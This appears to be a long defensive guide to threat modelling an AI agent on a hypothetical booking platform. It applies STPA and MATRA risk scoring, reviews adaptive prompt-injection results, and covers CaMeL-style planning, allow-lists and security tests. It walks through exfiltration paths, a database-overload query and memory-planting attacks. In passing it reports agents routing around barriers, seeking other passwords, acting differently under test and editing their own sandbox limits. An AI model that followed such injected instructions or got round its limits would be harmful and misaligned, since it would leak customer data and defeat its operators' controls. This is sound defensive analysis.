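System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety method for finding unsafe actions rather than attackers. Nancy Leveson developed it at MIT, and engineers use it for systems such as aircraft and cars. It is based on the idea that an accident can happen even when every part works as designed, because the parts together fail to keep the system within safe limits. The booking developer could apply the method's four steps to the cancellation request.

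1. Define the losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people involved want to avoid, such as customers losing bookings they have paid for. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss. Here, the hazard is that the database marks a valid, paid booking as cancelled.
2. Draw the control structure. This diagram shows who or what controls each part of the system, with commands going down and feedback coming back up. The developer instructs the agent, the agent sends queries to the database, and the payment software issues refunds according to what the database contains. The database reports the number of changed rows to the agent, but the developer gets only the agent's summary.
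3. Identify unsafe control actions. The analyst takes each command in the diagram and considers four ways it could create a hazard, as in the table below.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about. The agent may have wrong information about the database, the request may be ambiguous, or feedback may arrive late or not at all. A malicious email is another possible cause.

For the command "cancel these bookings", the third step gives the following results:

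| How the command can be unsafe | On the booking platform |
|---|---|
| The agent gives it when it shouldn't | The query also cancels paid bookings. |
| The agent doesn't give it when it should | Abandoned bookings keep their places, and other customers can't book. |
| The agent gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The query runs before the payment software has recorded that morning's payments, so it cancels bookings that customers have just paid for. |
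| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent saves the request as a standing rule and repeats the cancellation every night. |

The second row points to a further hazard, which the developer would add to the first step. In the third row, the agent's query is exactly what the developer asked for, with the condition in place, and it still cancels paid bookings. Van hamme and colleagues' attack tree for this accident requires a wrong query, so it would not include this case.

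The fourth step also changes how an analyst sees the missing condition. The agent made the mistake, but its effects grew because the payment software acted on the cancellations immediately and the developer never saw the row count. If the developer expected 40 cancellations, a row count of 3,000 would have been a warning by itself. An analyst who considered only the model's error could suggest little besides using a better model.

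Like STRIDE, STPA depends on the diagram. A diagram of OpenAI's test would have shown tens of thousands of agents with no connection between them, because that is what OpenAI intended. The analyst would have had to consider commands from sources that weren't supposed to exist, and the four prompts do little to encourage this. STPA is therefore better suited to errors and unwanted means than to agents that create new channels.

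### Can one threat model cover both?

OWASP argues that AI safety and AI security can no longer belong to separate teams once agents act on production data. Its example, as Help Net Security reports, is the Replit deletion, in which nobody attacked the agent. An attacker using prompt injection would have exploited the same permissions, so limiting them guards against both accidents and attacks.

The database case supports this, since a read-only account would stop both faulty and malicious changes. But the overlap is partial. A filter for suspicious emails doesn't affect the developer's own request. A clearer description of the database's columns helps the agent avoid mistakes but doesn't stop attackers.

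If OWASP is right, the threat model should assume that the agent may do anything its permissions allow, for whatever reason. A written instruction may make harm less likely, but the developer can't count it as a barrier. AISI similarly concluded from its own incident that containment should not rely on a model to stay within its bounds.

The objection to analysing accidents and attacks together is that their likelihoods can't be estimated in the same way. Van hamme and colleagues estimate the likelihood of an attack by comparing the attacker's skill with the skill the attack requires. An accident involves no attacker, so they assign the agent's error an inherent likelihood, which they judge to be moderate. This makes the overall risk high. The developer could improve on this judgement by giving the agent several hundred realistic requests on a copy of the database and counting the wrong queries.

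No similar count exists for an agent's motives. Skill is a poor guide, because a model able to attack a database will usually leave it alone. The model's own statements are unreliable, and its behaviour may change when it recognises a test. Circumstances matter too, since AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. Mythos 5's nine runs out of 43 come from one difficult test with the filters off, so the developer can't use them as a probability for the booking platform.

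An inherent likelihood also treats the harmful action as a chance event, which suits a forgotten condition better than a persistent agent. Axios observed that agents in the recent breaches kept looking for another way through when they met a barrier. If the booking agent's account were read-only and the developer still asked it to clear out old bookings, it might look for another password in the working folder, as an attacker would. Blocking one route would then lower the risk by less than the score suggests.

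These arguments are compatible, because OWASP's concerns what an agent is able to do and the objection concerns how likely it is to do it. A team can analyse permissions once for accidents and attacks alike, and still treat likelihood differently for each. The booking platform's threat model could state its assumptions like this:

- The agent will sometimes write a wrong query. The developer records the measured rate with the model's version and the date, and measures it again after changing the model.
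- The agent may pursue a permitted goal by means nobody anticipated, especially when the ordinary way is blocked. The model gives no probability for this and instead lists what would stop each harmful action if the agent attempted it.
- An instruction to change nothing does not prevent a change.
- Customers' agents may do things on the website that no customer asked for.

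## Ranking threats by likelihood and impact: a worked example

The booking platform's threat model now includes thefts, disruptions, impersonations and accidents, and a solo developer can't deal with all of them at once. One way to prioritize them is to rate how likely each is and how much harm it would do. MATRA (Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment), the method behind the booking-platform example, does this for AI agents. Van hamme and colleagues presented it at a workshop in July 2026.

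MATRA is based on NIST's 2012 guide, Special Publication 800-30. The guide names the factors to assess but "does not specify algorithms for combining values", so MATRA's scoring rule is Van hamme and colleagues' own. The guide also lets an organisation start from threats, from weaknesses, or from assets and the harm they could suffer, and MATRA uses the last of these. NIST warns that any starting point can hide some risks and suggests checking the result from a second one. The booking developer could do this by tracing untrusted text through the diagram.

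### Nine harmful outcomes

For each of the platform's seven assets, the developer considers how badly the business would suffer if a given threat source exposed it, altered it or made it unavailable. Van hamme and colleagues use three grades:

- Low: the harm is limited, and the business recovers quickly.
- Moderate: the harm is noticeable, and recovery takes effort and extra resources.
- High: the business suffers major disruption, large losses or serious damage to its reputation, and recovery is slow or impossible.

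The grade can depend on the source. For example, exposed credentials are rated High if an attacker takes them but Low if they leak by accident. From these grades, Van hamme and colleagues derive nine outcomes and give each the highest grade from any source.

| Asset | Harmful outcome | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Somebody steals the access keys | High |
| Messaging accounts | The agent sends unauthorised messages to customers or contacts | High |
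| Working folder | Source code or secrets leak | High |
| Conversation history and memory | False information enters long-term memory | Moderate |
| Agent software | A changed setting weakens its security | High |
| Production database | Heavy queries disrupt bookings and payments | High |
| Production database | Somebody steals customer records | High |
| Production database | Booking or invoice records become corrupted | High |
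| End users | The agent's messages trick customers into giving up their passwords | High |

Eight of the nine outcomes have the same impact, so their order depends on likelihood. The Moderate grade for memory needs care because, in the failed-payments attack, a false note in memory led to the theft of customer records. The developer should therefore include planted notes among the paths to that theft, which has High impact.

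### The scoring rule

Each outcome has an attack tree. Its objectives form an AND node, and the alternative paths to each objective form an OR node. The score takes four steps:

1. Rate each path. Capability fit compares the attacker's skill with the skill the path requires. Residual success is the chance that the path works despite the existing defences. Together they give the path a likelihood of Low, Moderate or High.
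2. Give each objective the likelihood of its easiest path, because an attacker can choose that one.
3. Give the outcome the likelihood of its hardest objective, because the attacker needs all of them.
4. Multiply likelihood by impact, counting Low as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3.

In symbols, where o is an objective and p is a path to it:

Likelihood of outcome = min over o ( max over p of L(p) )

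Risk = likelihood × impact

The possible scores are 1 (very low), 2 (low), 3 and 4 (both moderate), 6 (high) and 9 (very high). Eight of the nine outcomes have High impact and can only score 3, 6 or 9, so reducing their likelihood cannot bring them below 3. To get a lower score, the developer would have to reduce the harm itself, for instance by storing less information about customers.

NIST bases the likelihood of an attack on the attacker's intent, capability and choice of target. MATRA scores only capability, because the analyst has already removed attackers who lack a motive or a way in. Van hamme and colleagues rate the malicious customer's capability as low, the competitor's as moderate and the opportunistic outsider's as low to moderate. For accidents, MATRA uses inherent likelihood instead of capability fit.

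### Stealing customer records

As in the earlier attack tree, the attacker aims to make the model follow their instructions and to get the records out. Van hamme and colleagues score the theft assuming the attacker is a malicious customer who hides an instruction in an email attachment, for example in invisible characters.

The first objective is High whatever the developer does to the exits, because the agent is supposed to read customers' emails. The score therefore depends on the second objective. The table shows the residual success of each exit and the resulting risk. Van hamme and colleagues report the scores in the first, second and fourth rows, and the score in the third follows from their ratings.

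| Defences | Shell upload | Outgoing email | Image link | Ordinary link | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (default) | High | High | High | Moderate | 9 |
| Sandbox without network access | Low | High | High | Moderate | 9 |
| Sandbox and email allow-list | Low | Low | High | Moderate | 9 |
| Sandbox, allow-list and output sanitisation | Low | Low | Low | Low | 3 |

An email allow-list limits the addresses the agent can write to. Before the agent's reply reaches Telegram, output sanitisation removes or rewrites links that contain encoded data. The ordinary link starts at Moderate because the developer would have to click it.

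By default, the easiest exit and the first objective are both rated High, so the likelihood is High and the risk is 3 × 3 = 9. With the sandbox, the shell upload falls to Low, but the risk stays at 9 because the easiest exit is still High. As the attack tree showed, emails and Telegram messages are sent from outside the sandbox. With all three defences, every exit is Low. Getting the records out is now the harder objective, so the likelihood is Low and the risk is 1 × 3 = 3.

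The sandbox is still needed, because with only the other two defences, the agent could upload the records from the shell and the risk would again be 9. The sandbox must have at least one opening so that the agent can reach the database, and the developer should check that only database traffic can use it.

There are two reasons to doubt the final score of 3. The first is that the allow-list may not stop the theft. The attacker is a customer, and the list must include customers' addresses if the agent is to answer their emails directly. In that case, the agent could send the stolen records in its reply to the attacker, even though the list would stop it from writing to a stranger's "engineering" address.

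The other is the browser, which also runs outside the sandbox. An attacker could inject an instruction for the agent to open a web address the attacker controls, with customer records written into the address. Neither an email allow-list nor a filter on Telegram replies would prevent this. Under the maximum rule, one overlooked exit brings the score back to 9.

Willison (2025) uses similar logic for the lethal trifecta, where removing any one of three conditions stops the theft. MATRA's tree includes only two of those conditions as objectives. It leaves out the third, access to private data, because this agent can always query the database. A developer who restricted that access would need to add "reach the records" as a third objective for the restriction to lower the estimated likelihood.

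### Disrupting and corrupting the database

In the database disruption, a competitor plants an instruction on a web page that the developer asks the agent to research. The agent then runs the query that pairs every booking with every other booking, which produces ten billion pairs from 100,000 bookings. The competitor could also have the agent scan whole tables or open many database sessions at once.

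Both objectives, injection and overload, are High by default, which gives a risk of 9. Three limits reduce the overload objective to Low and the risk to 3:

- a time limit on each query
- a check that rejects a query if the database estimates that it will be too expensive
- a cap on the number of connections

The database error is the faulty cancellation query. Its first objective, a wrong query, has a Moderate likelihood, and its second, a change to the data, has a High likelihood while the agent has full access. The threat is only as likely as its harder objective, so its likelihood is Moderate and, with an impact of 3, its risk is 2 × 3 = 6. A read-only database account lowers the likelihood of the second objective to Low and the risk to 3, but it also stops the agent from cancelling any bookings, including the unpaid ones the developer wanted to cancel. Van hamme and colleagues suggest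 instead that a person confirm each change before the database makes it permanent.

| Outcome | Threat source | Default risk | Defences | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of customer records | Malicious customer | 9 | Sandbox, email allow-list, output sanitisation | 3 |
| Database disruption | Competitor | 9 | Query limits | 3 |
| Database error | Accident | 6 | Read-only account | 3 |

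The sandbox is no more help against disruption than against the database error. By default, theft and disruption tie for first. The method has no rule for breaking ties, but the developer could reasonably start with the query limits, because they are mostly database settings and don't restrict whom the agent can write to.

### Problems in the published scores

The lower scores are hard to reproduce from the published rules. To combine capability fit with residual success, MATRA uses a matrix that appears to read as follows:

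| Capability fit | Low residual success | Moderate residual success | High residual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

If so, it does not produce the 3 for the database error. Van hamme and colleagues rate harmful changes to the data as High by default. They also say that an accident's likelihood can't exceed its inherent likelihood, so the inherent likelihood must also be High. The read-only account lowers residual success to Low. The matrix combines High and Low into Moderate, which would leave the risk at 6.

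The two attacks raise a similar problem. If capability fit is High, the matrix rates a well-defended path Moderate, and the risk falls only to 6. A score of 3 requires a Moderate fit. The competitor has moderate capability, so a Moderate fit would mean that the overload, a one-line query, takes a high level of skill, which is hard to believe.

A simpler rule would produce all the reported scores. If a path's likelihood is the lower of its two ratings, and the attackers' capability fit is High, every defended path becomes Low. This rule also makes more sense for the read-only account, which blocks changes however often the agent writes a wrong query. A team that adopts MATRA should choose one rule and record it, since the choice determines whether these risks score 3 or 6.

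The database error is also graded inconsistently. The detailed impact ratings grade corrupted records as High when an attacker causes the damage but Moderate when an accident does. The accident scores 6 because the scoring uses each outcome's highest impact grade, whatever the source. Rated Moderate, it would score 4 by default and 2 with the read-only account. But in the example, paying customers lose their bookings and the payment software attempts mistaken refunds. That sounds closer to High, so the Moderate grade may be what should change.

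### Expert judgement

The ratings are the analyst's opinion. NIST cautions that risk assessments "are often not precise instruments of measurement", and that experts relying on their own experience can reach very different results. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In response, they keep the scales coarse and record a rating for every part of the tree, so that others can check the ratings.

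The case for rating email separately is stronger than the case for coarse scales. Because email has its own rating, a reader can see that the final score depends on the allow-list and can question that rating without rejecting the rest of the analysis. Coarse scales may reduce disagreement, but they also make each disagreement change the score more. If one analyst rates the defended email path Low and another rates it High, the same system scores 3 or 9. Van hamme and colleagues don't report a trial in which separate teams scored the same agent, so we don't know how often this would happen.

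They suggest using results from attack tests or operational logs to improve the ratings. Such data is still limited. Baek and colleagues found 22 studies that carried out a concrete attack on an agent, described it in enough detail and released material that others could use to repeat it. Incident reports can also help. MITRE, for example, used real OpenClaw incidents to identify techniques that attackers rely on (Sundar, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*). But incident reports don't show how many similar attempts failed, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

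Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, try to rely less on opinion. They analyse a healthcare assistant with the same maximum and minimum rules, but they score each step using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard for rating software flaws. They find a published flaw that resembles the step and reuse its ratings in the standard formula:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

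The four factors are how close the attacker must be to the system (attack vector), how difficult the conditions are (attack complexity), what access the attacker needs beforehand (privileges required), and whether a legitimate user must act (user interaction). A higher result means an easier attack. As in MATRA, impact enters the calculation only at the end, so a step such as hijacking a user's session can appear in several trees without anyone counting its harm twice.

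This ties the ratings to public records, so two analysts will get the same number provided they choose the same flaw. New attacks on language models may have no close match, in which case Nagaraja and Bahsi adapt the ratings of a similar flaw and document their reasons.

More precise numbers can also make a questionable rule harder to notice. Nagaraja and Bahsi adjust the difficulty of an attack according to whether most of the ways to prepare for it are easy or hard, and count a tie as hard. Suppose the booking agent's attacker can easily deliver an injection by either Telegram or email, and the developer then secures Telegram. One way is now hard and the other easy, so the tie makes the injection count as hard. With the standard CVSS weights, its exploitability falls from 2.8 to 1.6 in a typical case, even though the attacker can still send the same email. Nagaraja and Bahsi call their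 treatment of ties conservative, but here it understates the risk. MATRA's maximum rule would correctly leave the score unchanged.

Scores from different methods also can't be compared directly. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), a risk analysis of a network-monitoring agent, multiplies probability, impact and exploitability. In one of its examples, a threat rated 3, 3 and 1 scores 9. That is the highest score MATRA can give, but a threat rated 3 on all three factors would score 27 in this analysis. NIST makes the general point that numbers in a semi-quantitative assessment, which uses scales to represent judgements, don't keep their meaning outside that assessment. Even within MATRA, a fall from 9 to 3 doesn't mean expected losses have fallen by two-thirds.

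### What the minimum and maximum leave out

Van hamme and colleagues also concede that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact. Some invented probabilities show the size of the problem. Suppose stolen records have four possible exits, each with a 30 percent chance of working, independently of the others. An attacker who can try all four has this chance of getting the records out:

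1 − (1 − 0.3)⁴ = 0.76, or 76 percent

The maximum rule would rate this objective the same as one with a single 30 percent exit. The exits are not fully independent, because they all rely on the same model, so the true figure is probably lower than 76 percent.

The minimum rule can also overstate likelihood. If injection and data theft each have an independent 50 percent chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 25 percent, but the rule puts it at 50 percent. A team therefore can't assume that MATRA's scores are always too low or always too high.

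Likelihood also depends on how many times an attacker tries. NIST advises assessors to state a time period for likelihood, such as the next six months, but Van hamme and colleagues don't give one for their scores. If each malicious email had a 2 percent chance of working, independently of the others, 50 emails would give the attacker about a 64 percent chance of at least one success. An analyst who considered one email might rate this path Low, while another who considered a year of emails might rate it High.

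MATRA's published example also has only one agent. Van hamme and colleagues accept that multi-agent systems would test whether the method scales, and that it may need extensions to show how an attack spreads between agents. If the booking developer added a second agent to handle refunds, an email to the support agent could become an instruction to the refund agent. The tree would then need a path through both agents, and the developer would have to decide whether the refund agent's trust in the support agent makes that path easier than a direct attack.

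### The weakest link and the full attack surface

Because a single score has limits, Van hamme and colleagues recommend looking at each outcome in two ways. The weakest-link view covers only the easiest complete attack, which is what the score from 1 to 9 measures. The full-surface view covers every feasible path, to catch cases where many comparable paths add up to a serious risk.

For the theft of customer records, the number of exits rated Moderate or High falls from four to three when the developer adds the sandbox, to two with the allow-list, and to none with output sanitisation. The weakest-link score, however, stays at 9 until the last step. A developer who looked only at the score might abandon the sandbox because the score didn't improve. Looking only at the number of exits might lead the developer to stop after closing half of them, when the records would still be easy to steal.

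NIST's guide supports giving priority to the weakest link, because it says that attackers respond to defences by changing their timing, target or method, and that more sophisticated ones tend to take the path of least resistance. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study, also scores each risk by its most plausible path. The full-surface view is more useful for planning, because it shows which defences have to work together before the score can fall. It also matters more for attackers who don't choose carefully, such as an outsider who plants the same text on hundreds of web pages and waits for any agent to act on it.

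Van hamme and colleagues give no formula for the full surface, so the analyst has to judge how much several open paths add. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) suggests a broader set of factors:

R = f(E, F, I, D, O)

Here E is exposure, meaning how many users, documents, tools and outside channels can reach the system. F is how feasible the attack is, I is impact, D is the maturity of the defences and O is observability. Exposure would capture some of what the maximum rule ignores. But the function f has no stated rule for weighing the factors, so two teams could agree on all five and still calculate different risks.

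Both views depend on the paths in the tree. *ThreatForest* (2026), which presents a tool for generating attack trees from source code, notes that building detailed trees by hand requires deep knowledge of both the system and the possible attacks. The booking developer knows the system well but may know little about attacks on agents, and could miss an exit such as the browser. NIST lets assessors give a range instead of a single value when they are uncertain. For the theft of customer records, "3 if the agent cannot email customers or open unknown web addresses, otherwise 9" would be more useful to the developer than a plain 3.

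## Choosing mitigations and testing them

After ranking its threats, a team has to decide what to do about each one. For prompt injection, it can make the model less likely to follow an attacker's text or limit what the agent can do if the model follows it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) makes a similar distinction between heuristics, such as marking untrusted text so that the model ignores instructions in it, and architectures that keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that plans.

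Van hamme and colleagues recommend relying mainly on limits. A detector that misses one email leaves the booking agent with all its powers, whereas a limit still applies however the attacker words the email.

### Making an injection less likely

Developers of defences against prompt injection often report that almost no attacks get through. They usually test with a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker can study a defence and try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers. In most of the experiments, a program proposed an attack, observed the defended system's response, and revised the attack. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

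| Approach | How it works | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks off trusted text, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, or adds a safety prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | A separate detector classifies text as safe or unsafe | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
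| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model past its safety rules. The other defences address prompt injection. Fixed tests can be misleading. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2 percent attack success rate on the same benchmark where the adaptive attack reached 96 percent.

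The detectors failed partly because many successful injections looked like ordinary business messages. On the booking platform, an honest colleague could well write that reports on failed payments should be copied to an "accounts" address. A detector strict enough to block an injection worded that way would also block legitimate email. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, as one part of a wider defence.

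The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. The attackers also had plenty of computing power and, when attacking a detector, could see its confidence score. A customer who emails the booking agent sees only its replies, but could practise the attack on a copy first because OpenClaw is open source.

### Stronger models and stronger attackers

Newer models resist the older attacks much better. Google DeepMind's Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fall for fewer than 1 percent of the attacks that people wrote for a public competition. They then built a stronger attacker out of 16 AI agents, which worked in pairs and shared notes on what had worked. The agents had up to 320 tries in each of 100 invented scenarios. With Gemini 4 Argon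 as the attacker, the results were:

| Model under attack | Scenarios with no successful attack after 150 tries | After all tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer who replaced a leading model with one of them to save money could make injection much more likely.

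These figures probably overstate the danger to a real product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google runs outside its models. They also gave the attacker harmless goals, such as getting an agent that was booking a tutoring session to record somebody's blood pressure. They chose harmless goals to measure whether a model ignores stray instructions, separately from whether it recognises a dangerous one. A model that records the blood pressure might still refuse to email customer records to a stranger. But Kurakin and colleagues point out that an attacker can sometimes build a harmful result from harmless-looking steps.

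The earlier figure for Claude Opus 5, a 2.0 percent success rate after 15 attempts, doesn't contradict these results, because the model, the attacker and the number of attempts were all different. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing all three.

Another experiment suggests that simple checks outside the model can hold up better than the model itself. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attempts to extract secrets from nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary code that checked each response before delivering it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. A check like this may work well for the booking platform's database password, because a program can search for the exact text. Customer records are harder to filter because the agent has to include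 some of them in legitimate replies.

### Limiting what an injection can do

Each limit stops some attacks and leaves others open, so the developer has to match limits to the paths in the attack tree.

| Mitigation | On the booking platform | Threat it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | While answering a customer, the agent can read only that customer's bookings | A customer using the agent to read other people's records | Misuse of that customer's own bookings |
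| Isolation | Shell commands run in a sandbox without internet access | Uploads from the shell, and malicious code reaching other files | Data leaving by email or Telegram |
| Allow-list | The agent can write only to approved addresses | Records sent to a stranger | An attacker whose address is on the list |
| Output check | Ordinary code removes suspicious links from replies | Records hidden in an image link | Routes that bypass the check, such as the browser |
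| Separate planning | A model that hasn't read the email chooses the steps | Instructions hidden in the email | False information in the email |
| Human approval | The developer confirms each change to the database | Harmful changes, whether from an attack or a mistake | A tired or misled developer |

Least privilege alone may not be enough when an agent works for many people. OWASP also advises developers to check whether the person requesting an action has permission for it. On the booking platform, software outside the model would have to make this check using the customer's verified identity, because anyone can send an email in a customer's name.

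### CaMeL: planning before reading

Separate planning changes how the agent works. The booking agent uses one model both to read emails and to decide what to do next. Willison suggested in 2023 that developers use two models instead, and researchers at Google DeepMind developed the idea into a system called CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

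Suppose the booking developer asks the agent to send Anna her invoice, at the address she gave in her latest email. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. A privileged model reads the developer's request, but not the email. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch Anna's latest email, find the address in it, fetch the invoice, and send the invoice to that address.
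2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. To find the address, the interpreter passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns only an address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with labels called capabilities, which record where it came from and who may read it. The privileged model never sees the address.
5. Before the invoice goes out, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that examines the tool call and the labels and either allows or blocks it.

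If the email also contains an instruction to send every customer's records, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model can't query the database. An attacker could still get the quarantined model to return the wrong address. The first three steps don't prevent this, so the developer needs a policy, such as sending invoices only to addresses already on file.

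If the labels and policies are right, this design rules out whole classes of attack, whereas a detector only makes them less likely to succeed. But CaMeL treats the user, the planning model and the tools as trusted, so it would not have stopped the malicious email package postmark-mcp. It also doesn't stop the planning model from misunderstanding the developer and writing a bad plan.

The main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL and FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft, lose up to 30 percent of completed tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Some of the loss is hard to avoid because CaMeL fixes the plan before the email is read. A fixed plan suits a request like the one about Anna's invoice, but not an instruction to read the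 support inbox and do whatever each customer needs.

Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it gives the protected agent no human help but lets every action by the unprotected agent go through. Many real agents ask a person before doing anything important, so they counted the tasks an agent could finish without asking. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every important action finished 24.3 percent, FIDES finished 50.1 percent, and their own system, Prudentia, finished 59.1 percent. Prudentia does better because its planner has access to the security policies and can avoid steps that would break them.

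### Later versions of CaMeL

CaMeL checks its policies as the plan runs, so it may find a problem only after the agent has done most of the work. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before it runs. It converts the plan into a diagram of every order in which the steps could run, and a model checker then searches every path in the diagram for violations of a rule. On the booking platform, the rule could be that no refund happens before the developer approves it. If the check finds a violation, the planner gets the path that breaks the rule and can repair the plan.

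*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) addresses agents that keep data between requests. In its example, an agent saves an invoice on Monday that contains an attacker's bank details, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". This resembles the failed-payments attack on the booking platform. SPA's planner receives only a description of each stored item, such as its type. The contents keep their security labels, so a payment tool can refuse bank details that came from an untrusted source.

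Planning first limited attackers to four successes in 949 attacks on AgentDojo. Adding checks on where data came from reduced this to zero, but completed tasks fell from 53 percent to 29 percent because the checks also blocked many ordinary tasks that involve acting on outside information. On this evidence, the extra checks don't seem worthwhile against injected instructions, though they may be more useful against an attacker who plants false data. Girrens and Wang used a fixed attack that consists mostly of injected instructions, and they acknowledge that it hardly tests attacks that lie dormant in memory.

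*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner writes a long program in advance, with branches for what might appear, such as a cookie notice. The adapted design retained up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add steps to the program, but could use a fake cookie notice to send the agent down a branch that led to a malicious website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

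Developers may loosen such systems to get more work out of them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives the example of an option in FIDES that lets simple values, such as yes or no, pass a security policy because an attacker can do little with them. It recommends that reviewers examine such exceptions closely. On the booking platform, a single "yes" could be enough to cancel a booking.

### Where to put the checks

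Developers also need places in the agent's software to enforce these limits. OWASP's Agent Control Standard, an open specification, defines those places. According to its May 2026 launch announcement, the agent's software pauses at set points, such as when the agent receives input, calls a tool, saves a memory or hands work to another agent. A policy then allows, denies or modifies the action before it takes effect. The standard also covers a common log format and an inventory of the agent's components.

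For the booking platform, the pause before saving a memory is especially useful because a policy could block any rule that came from a customer's email. That would stop the failed-payments attack on Monday, before the agent touched any records.

OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is meant to carry the same policies from one agent framework to another. It doesn't specify what the policies should be, and a badly chosen policy will let attacks through at each of these points. The launch announcement reports no test of how well the standard works, and the standard's coordinators come from Zenity, which sells security for agents. Microsoft has a separate project with a similar purpose, the Agent Control Specification, also abbreviated ACS.

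### When a mitigation helps the attacker

Attackers can sometimes use a mitigation itself. Help Net Security reports two cases from coding agents. In Cursor, an allow-list made an attack easier because the tool ran the listed commands without asking, and those were the commands the attacker needed. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, the agent's output could change the limits of its sandbox. An allow-list is only as safe as the most harmful use of any item on it, and an agent should not be able to edit its own restrictions.

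Human approval has a similar weakness, since too many requests wear the approver out. Kolluri and colleagues propose asking fewer, broader questions. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, Prudentia can ask the user once whether to trust the email, instead of asking for approval of each item. With the o4-mini model, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES and completed nearly as many tasks.

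This saves effort but makes each answer matter more, because a user who wrongly trusts the email approves all ten actions, including any that an attacker added. The booking platform would be safer if it kept a separate approval for the few actions that are hard to undo, such as refunds and bulk cancellations. In either case, the approval screen should show the actual query and where its data came from, not the agent's description of them.

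The developer should therefore add each mitigation to the diagram and ask what can go wrong with it, as with any other component.

### Turning the threat model into tests

To answer the fourth question, whether the team did a good enough job, the developer has to find out if the mitigations work. The attack tree already contains a list of things to test, since each path describes how an attacker would get in and what they would try to do. The theft of customer records could produce these tests, all on a copy of the platform with invented customers:

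| Test | Passes if |
|---|---|
| Email the agent a log file with a hidden instruction to send other customers' records | No records reach the test attacker's address |
| Try to upload a file from inside the sandbox | The connection fails |
| Have the agent's account send an email to an address that isn't on the allow-list | The email doesn't leave |
| Plant a false rule in an email, start a new session, and ask for a list of failed payments | Only the developer receives the list |
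| Send 100 ordinary support questions | The agent still answers them correctly |

In the second and third tests, the developer bypasses the model and runs the attacker's commands directly, as if an injection had already succeeded, to see whether the limits hold. These tests need few resources and give nearly the same result every time. The first and fourth depend on the model, so the developer has to repeat them with different wording.

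The last test guards against a mitigation that works by making the agent useless. Baek and colleagues recommend reporting security together with how well the agent does its normal work and any delay or extra human effort the mitigation adds.

They also distinguish three levels of success for an attack, because studies use "attack success rate" for very different things. In the log-file attack, the model might first write a response that follows the hidden instruction, which is a model compromise. If the agent then changes its plan and chooses to query other customers' records, that is an agent compromise. If the records reach the attacker, that is system impact. A developer who recorded only system impact might conclude that the model had resisted the injection, when the allow-list had stopped the email, and so think the allow-list was safe to remove.

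A failed attack can also mislead testers about how safe an agent is. *RAISED* (2026) used an adaptive attack to test its own training method for resisting injection. In most set-ups, the attacking program never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from, and the paper does not count this as evidence that the defence was strong. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a weak agent may fail to carry out an attacker's task simply because the task is too hard for it. A better model could then make the agent more dangerous, even if it were no easier to fool.

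Chance matters too when the number of tests is small. Suppose 50 independent injection attempts all fail. The true success rate p could still be as high as the value that solves this equation, at the usual 95 percent confidence level:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.06

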